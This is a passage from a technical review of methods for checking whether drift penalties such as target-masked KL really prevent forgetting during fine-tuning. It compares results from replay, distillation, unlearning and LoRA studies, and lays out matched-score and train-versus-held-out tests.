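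WikiText and LAMBADA, both shifted sets, provide slightly less direct evidence because the researchers used validation data from them to choose λ, so the scores may be a little optimistic. The researchers also tested factual questions, school mathematics, code and translation, none of which had influenced that choice. Scores based on the probability of the correct text worsened by 9.5% to 29% without the penalty, but stayed within 1.5% of the original with it. The same λ also worked on Llama, Mistral and Phi models.

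However, perplexity depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next, so it does not measure drift. If fine-tuning doubles that probability at half the positions and halves it at the other half, perplexity stays the same even though every prediction has changed. The larger model's WikiText perplexity ended 2% below the original's, so its outputs had changed, on average for the better. Measuring KL on WikiText, as Chavan and colleagues did, would show how much they changed.

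#### How much the masking adds

Xu and colleagues also compared several penalties on the smaller model, averaging over three training runs.

| Method | Target perplexity | Increase in WikiText perplexity | Increase in LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.05 | 37% | 42% |
| L2-SP | 3.03 | 32% | 35% |
| EWC | 3.01 | 28% | 31% |
| Full forward KL | 2.86 | 10% | 12% |
| Target-Masked KL | 2.87 | 4% | 2% |

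EWC and L2-SP learned less and forgot more than either KL penalty, much as the weight penalties did in the study by Kaplan and colleagues. The full KL learned as much as the masked version, which is surprising because the argument for masking is that the full KL opposes learning. Masking improved retention instead, though by an uncertain amount. In this table the full KL prevented 16 to 24 percentage points less of the damage, but in a separate test at the same λ the gap was only 1 to 4 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from penalising outputs at all, and a smaller part from leaving out the correct token.

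The method failed to control forgetting with two other variants of LoRA. PiSSA starts from the most important directions in the original weights, and without a penalty it raised WikiText perplexity by 136%. Target-Masked KL cut that increase to 47%, which was still worse than standard LoRA with no penalty. With AdaLoRA, which removes less useful parts of the update during training, the penalty reduced the increase only from 73% to 67%. AdaLoRA also failed to learn the target task, as its target perplexity rose from 3.21 to 4.96 without the penalty and to 5.08 with it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a training schedule too short for AdaLoRA to stabilise, so the AdaLoRA result reflects the schedule more than the penalty.

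## Train-versus-held-out comparisons: testing for memorised retention data

A model that has memorised its penalty set drifts little on that set but much more on similar inputs. Researchers test for this by computing the same drift measure on the penalty set and on held-out inputs and looking at the gap. The studies by Jung, Xu, and Lin and Sun all report held-out results without the matching figure for the penalty's own inputs, so evidence on the gap comes mostly from research on replay, distillation and unlearning.

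### Reading the gap

With an unpenalised run as the baseline, one can calculate how much of the penalty's effect carries over to new inputs:

share carried over = (reduction in held-out drift) / (reduction in penalty-set drift),

where each reduction is the unpenalised run's drift minus the penalised run's. In the invented table of the first section, the memorised run cut drift by 0.38 on the penalty set and by 0.02 on held-out inputs, a share of 5%. The controlled run's share was 94%. The under-adapted run's was 97%, so a high share rules out memorisation but not under-adaptation.

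If memorisation causes the gap, the gap should also widen as the penalty set shrinks or as training repeats it more often. The two usually change together. A run of 1,000 steps with 32 texts per step draws 32,000 texts, so it uses each text once if the set holds 32,000 texts and 64 times if it holds 500. If the reference model writes the texts, a third run can separate the two effects by using the same 500 prompts 64 times each, with a newly sampled answer each time. The gap will close if the repeated answers caused it and remain if there were too few prompts.

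### Replay overfits its examples and still helps

Replay researchers have worried about memorisation since at least 2017. Chaudhry and colleagues (2019) found that models memorise the stored examples completely, yet replay still improved their performance on new examples of the old tasks. Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) tried to explain both findings in *Rehearsal revealed*. They hypothesised that replay works because it keeps the model in the same low-loss region, a connected set of weights for which the old task's loss is small, and that the model also overfits the stored examples and therefore generalises worse than it could.

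They trained image classifiers on sequences of five tasks from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and Mini-ImageNet (more varied photographs). Each task had two classes for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and five for Mini-ImageNet. They stored 50 examples per task for MNIST and 100 for the others, and each training batch mixed 10 new examples with 10 stored ones.

To test the first hypothesis, they took the weights w₁ after the first task and w₂ after the second, and measured the first task's loss at points along the line (1 − α)w₁ + αw₂. If the two models lay in separate low-loss regions, the loss would rise and then fall between them. It rose steadily from w₁ to w₂, with no hump in any of 100 Mini-ImageNet runs. The same held after five tasks. Lines between models trained with different stored examples showed no hump either.

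The results also supported the second hypothesis. After the second and fifth tasks, the loss on the stored examples was about zero, while the loss on test examples of the same task had risen. A developer who checked only the stored examples would have seen no forgetting.

Verwimp and colleagues argue that memorisation alone does not explain the damage. The new task also pulls the model to the edge of the low-loss region, where the loss on the stored examples is a poor estimate of the loss on all old data. Suppose a single weight w grows as the model learns the new task. The loss on all old data stays near zero until w reaches 1, but the loss on the stored examples stays near zero until w reaches 1.5, because none of them is sensitive to changes in w between 1 and 1.5. Training moves w to about 1.5, where the loss on the stored examples is still near zero but the loss on all old data has already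 risen. A drift penalty can fail in the same way, because it counteracts the task loss only where the model's drift is measurable on the penalty set.

Based on this account, the researchers tried to move the model back from the edge by running 1 to 20 extra updates on the stored examples alone after each task. The table shows average test accuracy over all five tasks, without and with the extra updates.

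| Dataset | 100 stored examples | 500 stored examples | 1,000 stored examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 72.9% → 82.3% | 87.1% → 90.0% | 90.2% → 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.7% → 47.4% | 65.1% → 66.2% | 70.7% → 70.8% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 25.7% → 29.8% | 39.7% → 42.3% | 46.6% → 47.4% |

More training on the same examples helped, which suggests that repetition by itself did not do the harm. On MNIST and Mini-ImageNet, it helped most when the store was smallest. The gains on CIFAR-10 are about the same size as the variation between runs. A developer could try the same thing with a penalty by finishing with a few updates on the penalty alone, then checking whether held-out drift falls and how much performance on the target task is lost.

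These were small classifiers trained on labels, not language models with a KL penalty. Accuracy rose with the size of the store, but this is weaker evidence of memorisation than the loss gap, because a larger store contains more information about the old tasks.

### Repeated and fresh texts in a language model

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, ran an experiment close to the three-run design above. Sheikh trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, so all the training text came from the reference model. Every version received 140 updates, each on 32 solutions.

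The drift measure, B, is the average fall in log-probability per token in solutions that the original model wrote. It estimates forward KL per token. The table gives B as a percentage of the original model's loss on those solutions.

| Version | Problems | Times each solution was seen | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 579 | 7.7 | 24% |
| Once-trained | 4,480 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| Fresh-solution | 579 | 1.0 | 0.1% |

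The drilled version's loss on its own training texts fell from 0.453 to 0.277 nats per token, but its loss on other solutions by the original model rose by 0.111. Both sets came from the same source, so this is a train-versus-held-out gap. It also grew with repetition, with B at 0.1% after 1.1 passes, 3.4% after 3.3 passes and 24% after 7.7. The fresh-solution version saw the same 579 problems just as often and barely drifted, so the cause was the repeated text, not the small number of problems. All three versions solved about 95% of held-out problems, so none of this was visible in accuracy.

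The result applies to replay more directly than to a KL penalty. Suppose the reference model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each, and the stored answer happens to be "yes". Repeated training on that answer pushes "yes" towards 100% and forward KL grows without limit, so memorising replayed text can itself create drift. If the answer is sampled again at each visit, half the answers are "no" and the best fit stays at 50%. A KL penalty over the full vocabulary has its minimum at 50% even if training uses the same text a thousand times, although memorising the penalty's inputs can leave drift uncorrected elsewhere.

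The drilled version was also more fragile. After one further epoch on unrelated instructions, its accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.0%, while the other two versions lost nothing. Further runs showed an effect in the same direction, but its size varied. In a harsher test of 20 updates at three times the learning rate, the drilled version's extra accuracy loss ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across four sets of drilled problems.

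Even so, replaying the memorised solutions protected accuracy on held-out problems. Sheikh replaced two of the 32 examples in each batch of the harsher test with the drilled version's old training texts. Some 40 texts were replayed, all of which the model had already seen about eight times. Held-out accuracy ended at 91.5% with replay and 59.3% without it. When the later training used puzzles with bare answers, the figures were 55.8% and 22.5%.

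Chaudhry and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers, but it may have a special cause here. The later training had mostly suppressed the model's habit of reasoning at length. Twenty updates on examples of reasoning with almost no mathematics closed 97% to 98% of the gap to the once-trained version. A few examples may be enough to preserve one general habit, but they would probably do much less to preserve thousands of separate facts.

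### Distillation: failing to optimise or failing to generalise

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The loss is usually the forward KL from teacher to student, which many drift penalties also use, with the reference model in place of the teacher. In the main experiments of *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), this was the only loss, yet the student often failed to match the teacher.

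They measured agreement, the share of inputs on which the teacher and student give the same top answer, on both the test data and the distillation data. If agreement is low even on the distillation data, the optimiser has failed to find a student that matches the teacher well. If it is high there but low on the test data, the student has fitted the distillation examples without becoming a copy of the teacher.

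A small network trained to copy a digit classifier agreed with it on over 99% of test images. But on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photograph, a 56-layer student with exactly the teacher's architecture agreed with its teacher on less than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the distillation data. With only flipped and cropped versions of the original images, agreement on the distillation data was almost perfect, so the student had failed to generalise. More varied distillation data was harder to match, and agreement on it fell to 95% with the synthetic images and to 60% when the researchers combined rotation, vertical flips and colour changes.

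That last setting had the worst agreement on its own training data, yet better test agreement than other settings that fitted theirs more closely. Similarly, a varied penalty set may show higher drift in the training log than a narrow one but lower drift on held-out inputs, so the log can rank the two sets in the wrong order.

In another experiment, a 20-layer student agreed with its teacher on 79% of training images after 300 epochs and only 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. With 25% of the teacher's weights in the mixture, students still ended far from the teacher, but with 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Fine-tuning normally starts from the reference model's exact weights, where the penalty is already zero, so optimisation failure is less likely than in distillation. A strong task loss can still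 pull the model away. If drift on the penalty set is high, a larger λ may help.

Stanton and colleagues also tested whether it matters if the teacher has trained on the distillation data. They trained teachers on one half of CIFAR-100 and distilled students on either half. Students distilled on the half their teacher had not seen matched it better on test images but were less accurate. A teacher tends to be confident and correct on images it trained on, so its outputs on them are probably less informative about how it behaves elsewhere. This is a reason for a penalty set to include text that the reference model has not trained on, but the improvement was small, and the best agreement in this experiment was about 85%.

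### The independent-teacher control

Two models can agree often because both are usually right, without either having copied the other. Suppose three separately trained models answer 55%, 75% and 95% of test questions correctly. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of questions, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%.

Stanton and colleagues therefore trained a second student with the same procedure but a different, independently trained teacher, and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. It often agreed nearly as much as the first teacher's own student did. In those cases, most of that student's agreement came from being a good classifier rather than from copying its teacher.

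A similar control would work for a drift penalty. One run penalises divergence from the original model. A second run is identical except that it penalises divergence from a comparable, separately trained model with the same vocabulary. The researchers then measure each run's drift from the original model on held-out inputs. Suppose drift is 0.40 without a penalty and 0.07 in the first run. If drift in the second run is 0.10, a pull towards almost any competent model achieves most of the reduction, perhaps because it slows learning. If it is 0.38, the reduction depends on the original model's particular outputs.

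The analogy is limited because a distilled student starts from random weights, while both of these runs start as copies of the original model. The second penalty also pulls its run away from the original, so high drift in that run is partly a result of the penalty itself. The control is therefore most informative when that drift is low.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, used a simpler control. For each distilled student, they trained a twin on ordinary labels with the same architecture, settings and data, then subtracted the twin's agreement with the teacher from the student's. They also varied the amount of data, from 2% of the teacher's training set to all of it. On CIFAR-100, distilled students beat their twins by 9.8 percentage points of accuracy with 2% of the data, 25.5 points with 10% and 2.1 points with all of it. The extra agreement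 on test data rose and fell with these gains, although students never agreed with the teacher 100% of the time.

A student can learn something about its teacher from few examples and apply it to new ones, which is encouraging for small penalty sets. The teacher's particular probabilities also seem to matter. When Lanzillotta and colleagues softened the labels evenly across all classes, without a teacher, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by less than one point.

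In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) used distillation to train Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3 student language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Small Qwen students agreed with a 14-billion-parameter teacher on as many as 94.5% of final answers in MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. Yet across students, agreement on MultiArith was negatively correlated with performance (rank correlation −0.63), and on most other tests the relationship was weak. The similarity between the students' and the teacher's written reasoning was also largely unrelated to performance.

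The 94.5% agreement is hard to interpret without an independent teacher for comparison, because two models that both solve easy arithmetic will agree however they were trained. Agreement on evaluation tasks also cannot show whether the remaining disagreement comes from poor optimisation or poor generalisation. Distinguishing the two would require measuring agreement on the distillation data as well.

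### Retained examples after unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of some training examples while preserving the model's behaviour on the rest, so the retained examples play a role much like that of a penalty set. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning makes the retained examples easier to recognise as training data. They used membership inference, in which an attacker guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. The table shows how many retained images the attack correctly identified as training examples before and after an 18-layer image classifier underwent unlearning.

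| Unlearning method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 80.6% → 87.7% | 81.3% → 86.9% | 70.9% → 86.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 79.1% → 88.0% | 82.4% → 88.4% | 71.1% → 82.9% |
| Weight pruning | 81.3% → 84.1% | 82.5% → 91.1% | 71.1% → 81.3% |
| Partial retraining (SISA) | 72.9% → 79.5% | 63.3% → 74.4% | 70.0% → 79.3% |
| Full retraining | 80.3% → 92.9% | 82.0% → 92.7% | 72.3% → 86.4% |

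SCRUB is the closest to a drift penalty. It uses the original model as a teacher and trains the new one to match it on retained examples but not on the examples to forget. The share of retained images that the attack recognised rose by 6 to 15 points. (For full retraining, another table in the paper gives figures 2 to 3 points lower after unlearning, still well above those before it.)

These percentages are not enough on their own, because an attack that labelled every image a training example would score 100%. But Fu and colleagues also report that the model's outputs on retained and unseen images moved further apart. They attribute this to the updates fitting the retained examples more closely once the forgotten ones no longer influence training.

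The result shows that a procedure meant to preserve behaviour can widen the difference between the examples it preserves and new ones. It does not show that matching the original model causes this, because recognition also rose by 11 to 14 points with full retraining, which involves no such matching. An example can also be easy to recognise because the model is unusually confident about it, even if its outputs have drifted little.

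The researchers also found recognisable examples in a language model. They fine-tuned the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to classify sentence sentiment, and it memorised heavily, with 99% accuracy on training sentences and 46% on test sentences. After they made the model unlearn 2% of the training sentences, an attack that sorted sentences into retained, forgotten and unseen had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 71% on the retained ones, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

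A membership test could also supplement the comparison of average drift. Researchers would repeatedly pick one penalty-set input and one held-out input at random, and record the percentage of pairs in which the penalty-set input has the lower drift. A result near 50% gives no sign of memorisation, and a result near 100% is a clear sign. A few extreme KL values can dominate an average but have little effect on this percentage. The unpenalised run again provides the baseline.

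### The anchor test

Sheikh also tried to prevent drift during repeated training, in an exploratory experiment on arithmetic puzzles. The drilled model trained for about eight passes over 579 correct solutions. Two further versions added an anchor of 32 fresh samples from the starting model to every batch, with a weight of 0.25 or 1. Because the samples were fresh, training on them pulled the model towards the starting model on average, much as a forward-KL penalty would. A fourth version, the dilution control, added 32 ordinary instruction examples instead, to test how much of any benefit came simply from adding other data.

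In the table, "fit" is the fall in loss on the drilled solutions, relative to drilling alone. B is in nats per token. The last two columns give accuracy before and after 20 updates on unrelated puzzles with bare answers.

| Version | Fit | B | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling alone | 100% | 0.139 | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| Anchor, weight 0.25 | 99% | 0.022 | 78.6% | 27.9% |
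| Anchor, weight 1 | 85% | 0.0085 | 75.3% | 48.2% |
| Dilution control | 36% | 0.013 | 85.7% | 25.3% |

The anchor appeared to work at first, since a higher weight lowered drift and preserved more accuracy while the model still learned most of the drilled text. Memorisation of the anchor samples cannot explain the low B, because each sample was new.

Sheikh warns, however, that the low B is "partly by construction", since the anchor trains on samples from the same distribution that B is measured on. The low score is good evidence that the anchor reduced drift on that distribution, but much weaker evidence that it protected the model more generally. The version with weight 1 had a B of only 0.0085 but lost 27.1 points in the later training, while the starting model and two other versions without heavy repetition lost 2.1 to 4.2. Drilling evidently did some damage that B does not measure.

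The test of protection also failed a check that Sheikh had set in advance. At the start of the later training, every version was supposed to score within 5 points of the drilled model, with answers limited to 4,096 tokens. The anchored versions trailed by 8.1 and 10.7 points, partly because they had learned to write longer searches. Under the registered rules, the experiment could not establish whether the anchor protects a model.

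The dilution control drifted less than the weaker anchor, although it was not trained on any samples from the starting model. But it also learned only 36% as much of the drilled text, so its low drift may be due to under-adaptation. It therefore remains unknown how much of the anchor's effect came from its pull towards the starting model and how much came from dilution.

### Fresh and context-free samples

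The surest way to prevent memorisation is to use each penalty text only once. The reference model is frozen, so a developer can generate all the text before training begins. The run of 1,000 steps with 32 texts each would need 32,000 texts. The training code computes the drift on each batch before updating the weights, when the model has not yet trained on those texts. The logged drift is therefore already a held-out measurement, with no memorisation gap.

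If the prompts come from a fixed pool, the model may still adapt to them, even when the answers are new. Sheikh's fresh-solution version suggests this need not be serious, since it used 579 problems almost eight times each and barely drifted. Marek and colleagues avoided the problem with context-free generation, in which the model writes the opening of each text as well as its continuation.

Context-free samples also make the penalty easier to interpret. If the reference model writes texts y without a prompt,

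KL(reference || trained) over whole texts = average over y of [ sum over positions of the forward KL for the next token ].

The sum on such samples is therefore an unbiased estimate of the divergence between the two models' distributions over complete texts, as long as sampling leaves the reference model's probabilities unchanged. Always picking the most probable token, or excluding improbable ones, would bias the estimate.

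Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, may reduce memorisation when a developer cannot avoid reusing data. In the Pythia experiment, dropout lowered the attack's F1 score on retained sentences from 74% to 44% for models retrained without the forgotten sentences. Test accuracy fell by about 4 points.

Fresh samples solve only the problem of repetition. If a type of text makes up one in 100,000 of the reference model's samples, it has only a 27% chance of appearing among 32,000 of them. A model can lose its ability to handle such text while the penalty stays low. User prompts may be this rare, because a model that generates without context will not necessarily write anything resembling a user's request. Measuring drift on a shifted set could reveal the loss, but measuring it on more context-free samples would not, for the reason that applied to Sheikh's anchor.

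Text from the reference model also seldom shows new behaviour, so measuring that kind of drift still requires text that the fine-tuned model wrote.

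## Matched comparisons: testing whether the penalised model simply learned less

A model that was never fine-tuned would pass every memorisation test in the previous section, because it has no drift on any input. Low held-out drift is therefore weak evidence that the penalty works unless we also know how much of the target task the model learned.

Under-adaptation is a realistic worry, because KL penalties can slow learning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) proved that in a simplified planning problem, a KL penalty preserves some of the variety in the base model's answers but lowers training accuracy. This can be a good trade if the base model is already capable, but the penalty may keep a weak model from learning better answers.

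A penalty can also delay a problem without solving it. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), researchers rewarded models for their own certainty, which eventually made their answers collapse into short, overconfident ones. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a KL penalty delayed this collapse but did not prevent it. Comparing the penalised and unpenalised runs at the same training step would have shown a benefit, partly because the penalised run was not as far along towards collapse.

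### The matching procedure

To separate control from slow learning, researchers can compare drift at equal target scores instead of at equal training steps:

1. Choose the target test, the held-out inputs and the drift measure before training.
2. Fine-tune without the penalty, save many checkpoints, and record the target score and held-out drift of each.
3. Repeat this with several learning rates, and draw a curve through the lowest drift reached at each score.
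4. Run the penalised training with several values of λ and record the same two numbers.
5. Compare each penalised run with the curve at the same target score.

The table below gives invented results for three unpenalised checkpoints and two penalised runs.

| Model (invented data) | Target score | Held-out drift |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, early | 60% | 0.05 |
| Unpenalised, middle | 80% | 0.15 |
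| Unpenalised, final | 90% | 0.40 |
| Penalised run A | 80% | 0.14 |
| Penalised run B | 80% | 0.06 |

Run A's drift was 0.14, which is 65% lower than the final unpenalised model's 0.40. But when the unpenalised model had the same score as run A, 80%, its drift was only 0.15. So 0.25 of the 0.26 reduction came from learning less, and only 0.01 came from the penalty controlling drift. Run B's penalty did control drift, which was 0.06, 60% lower than the unpenalised model's at the same score.

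We can also match the models on drift and compare their scores. Linear interpolation between the first two checkpoints gives a score of about 62% for an unpenalised model with a drift of 0.06, and Run B scored 18 points higher.

Noise in the target score also affects the comparison. With 400 test questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 2 points. Linear interpolation between the checkpoints gives an unpenalised model a drift of 0.14 at 78% and 0.20 at 82%. Run A's drift of 0.14 is at the bottom of this range, while run B's 0.06 is far below it.

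Linear interpolation between checkpoints can also bias the comparison. For a penalised run that scores 85%, interpolating between the last two unpenalised checkpoints gives a drift of 0.275. If drift rises faster towards the end of training, the true unpenalised drift is lower than this, and the comparison makes the penalty look more effective than it is. Saving more checkpoints reduces this error. But if no penalised run scores above 80%, the penalty's effect at 90% remains unknown.

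### Early stopping, lower learning rates and other cheap baselines

A penalty uses extra computing resources. He and Hu's attention penalty, for example, made each training step about 25% slower, and they had to load a second copy of the model to compute the penalty's targets. A useful penalty should therefore achieve something that changes to training that use fewer resources can't.

Early stopping is the simplest such change, since it means choosing an earlier point on the unpenalised curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found a case where a KL penalty did no better than early stopping. Researchers trained language models against one reward model, the proxy, and judged them with another, the "gold" model, which stood in for human judgement. At a given KL distance from the starting point, the gold score was the same whatever the strength of the penalty. The paper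 described the penalty's effect on the gold score as "akin to early stopping".

In Tang and Munos's mathematics experiment, models trained with a stronger penalty reached the same reward at a lower KL. This is compatible with the 2022 result, although it seems to be the opposite, because Tang and Munos measured reward on the training task. In the 2022 experiments, the gap between proxy and gold scores was also larger with a penalty, so at a given KL the penalised models must have had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. Together, the findings suggest that a matched comparison should use a target test that training did not optimise directly.

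A lower learning rate makes each update smaller. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025) found that a lower rate can greatly reduce the damage to general abilities while keeping target performance comparable. However, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a counterexample from training Qwen3-14B-Base on worked reasoning.

| Learning rate and training | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | IFEval (following instructions) | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) |
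|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.7% | 64.2% | 61.8% |
| 0.00005, one epoch | 44.3% | 54.3% | 69.3% |
| 0.00001, one epoch | 28.7% | 40.5% | 58.6% |
| 0.00001, two epochs | 39.0% | 41.6% | 69.4% |

At the lower rate, the model learned less mathematics and lost more of its instruction-following ability. Its MMLU-Pro score at this rate fell during the first epoch and then rose well above where it started. Forgetting does not always grow steadily with training, so the baseline needs runs at several learning rates and evaluations at many checkpoints. Even a good learning rate may leave some damage, so *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* proposes a reweighted training loss.

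Researchers can also train fewer weights, as LoRA does, or combine the original and fine-tuned models afterwards. Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* that such a combination kept general knowledge and outperformed the fine-tuned model on its own task. The combination is a demanding baseline because it needs no further training.

*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) presents Anchored Learning, which limits how far a model moves from a reference that itself moves during training. Ordinary fine-tuning scored highest on the target tasks but badly damaged general abilities. Comparing Anchored Learning only with ordinary fine-tuning therefore can't rule out under-adaptation, since the anchored model may have kept more general ability because it learned less. The comparison with Low-SFT, a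 gentler version of ordinary fine-tuning, is more useful. On a set of synthetic mathematics problems, Anchored Learning kept more general ability than Low-SFT at a comparable target score, for every model size tested.

### LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) ran an early matched comparison on large language models. They called it "trivial" that a model which changes less also forgets less, and asked whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when both reach the same score on the target task.

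They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, using up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or up to 16 epochs of questions and answers. They tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning, trained for many different durations, and plotted the target score against the average score on three benchmarks of common sense and science. LoRA's rank determines how many weights it trains, and the table shows results for rank 256, the highest they used.

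| Training data | Best target score, full fine-tuning | Best target score, LoRA | Forgetting at the same target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 26.3% | 22.4% | LoRA forgot less |
| Code questions | 49.7% | 49.8% | LoRA forgot less |
| Raw mathematical text | 29.3% | 20.3% | About equal over the range LoRA reached |
| Mathematics questions | 64.2% | 63.4% | Full fine-tuning forgot slightly less |

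Under-adaptation therefore did not fully explain LoRA's advantage on code, but on mathematics that advantage disappeared or reversed. LoRA often learned less at lower ranks. After four epochs of code questions, LoRA with rank 16 solved 35.8% of the test problems, compared with 49.8% for rank 256. Rank 16 forgot less than any other method in that comparison, but never reached a score at which the researchers could compare it with full fine-tuning.

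Biderman and colleagues also tested two standard regularisers on the code questions: weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero, and dropout in the attention layers. Models trained with either one learned and forgot about as much as those trained with plain full fine-tuning.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, confirmed that LoRA can forget less even when it learns equally well. When they fine-tuned the small model RoBERTa on six classification tasks, LoRA matched full fine-tuning's accuracy while losing less of the model's original ability to predict text. But at high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Changing α, the number that scales LoRA's update, also made forgetting much worse while leaving target accuracy about the same.

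They traced much of the forgetting to "intruder dimensions", strong directions in the fine-tuned weights that don't resemble any in the original weights. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, shrinking the strongest intruder in each weight matrix to 30% of its size reduced forgetting by a third and test accuracy by only 0.1%. Much of the forgetting was therefore unnecessary for the model's score on the target task.

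### Tune for Retention

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) showed in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that a comparison at one learning rate can be very misleading. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks: chemistry questions, software tool use and US bar exam questions. For each task they tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes (the number of examples per update), then measured average accuracy on nine kinds of ability the model already had, including programming, mathematics and refusing harmful requests.

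Many learning rates gave a target score within 3 percentage points of the best, but forgetting varied sharply among them. On chemistry and tool use, these rates could cause losses of more than 12 points, which the researchers call catastrophic. On chemistry, choosing the learning rate by target score alone, rather than weighting target score and forgetting equally, raised the target score by 2.2 points but increased the loss of earlier abilities from 1.4 to 8.5 points.

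In a separate test on tool use, a model trained with a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 64 scored 67.4% on the target task, but its average on six earlier abilities fell from 65.0% to 54.3%. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16, it scored 66.3% and its average on the earlier abilities fell only to 63.5%. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so the difference in target score is about one question.

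The result matters for penalties because a penalised run could look much better than the high-rate run but no better than the low-rate one. Joshi and colleagues found this problem in published comparisons of ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They repeated four of these comparisons on Llama models, changing only the learning rate and batch size of ordinary fine-tuning. Each cell shows the change in target score, then in the average of five other abilities, in percentage points.

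| Model and target task | Fine-tuning, higher rate | Fine-tuning, lower rate | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

The lower rate removed most of the forgetting in all four cases. On the 8B model trained on MMLU, it eliminated the forgetting and improved the target score. Most of the forgetting in these comparisons came from the settings, which casts doubt on earlier claims that ordinary fine-tuning causes severe forgetting because it trains on text the model did not generate. GRPO still learned more and forgot less on the 1B model trained on MMLU.

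A difference between methods also remained on the bar exam questions when the researchers allowed a loss of at most 3 points in earlier abilities. Under that limit, a version of the on-policy self-distillation that Davion and Rui studied improved the target score by 18.5 points, while ordinary fine-tuning improved it by only 7.3. On chemistry and tool use, the two methods were about equal under the same limit.

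Early stopping would not have matched a lower learning rate here, because at high rates severe forgetting began early in training. A high-rate run stopped early would therefore be too weak a baseline for a penalty.

The choice of benchmarks also affects how much forgetting is measured. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tasks that require a written answer, but by only 3 to 8 on multiple-choice tasks. Biderman and colleagues used only multiple-choice benchmarks to measure forgetting, so they may have understated it. Joshi and colleagues measured lost abilities rather than KL, but also tracked how far the weights moved. That distance was not noticeably different in the runs with catastrophic forgetting.

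### Comparing logit, weight and attention anchors

He and Hu compared three penalties meant to keep Llama-2-7B close to its original state. The logit anchor is a reverse-KL penalty on output probabilities, the weight anchor penalises the squared change in all the weights, and the attention anchor is AnchorTune. They trained each version for 5,000 steps on a mixture of instructions and measured accuracy on 240 MMLU questions.

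| Version | MMLU accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.1% | – |
| No penalty | 37.5% | 0.407 |
| Logit anchor | 38.3% | 0.373 |
| Weight anchor | 36.3% | 0.419 |
| Attention anchor | 36.7% | 0.375 |

All three penalties preserved the original accuracy, but training without a penalty did too, so there was no forgetting to prevent. The differences are also well within the noise. When He and Hu repeated the attention-anchor run with two other random seeds, accuracy ranged from 31.3% to 42.9%. They ran the other two penalties only once each.

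According to the paper, the weight anchor preserved the model "at the cost of any meaningful fine-tuning signal". That would be a clear case of under-adaptation, but the comparison includes no score on the instruction data to confirm it, and the calibration errors suggest otherwise. Without a penalty, calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.15 after 100 steps to 0.407 by the end. With the weight anchor it ended at 0.419, so that model had apparently changed about as much as the unpenalised one.

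The weight anchor may have been too weak to prevent learning. Its λ was 0.0000001, so if each of the model's 7 billion weights had moved by 0.001, the penalty would have added only 0.0007 to the loss. A target score for each version would show whether the anchor stopped the model from learning or barely affected it. Lin and Sun's comparison, described earlier, is more informative because it was made at similar target loss.

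### Controls for per-problem anchoring

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, tested whether several simpler explanations could account for the benefit of a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning on mathematics makes a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but it can eliminate rare correct solutions that the original model would find in many attempts. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition problems. The share solved in one attempt rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 68.3%.

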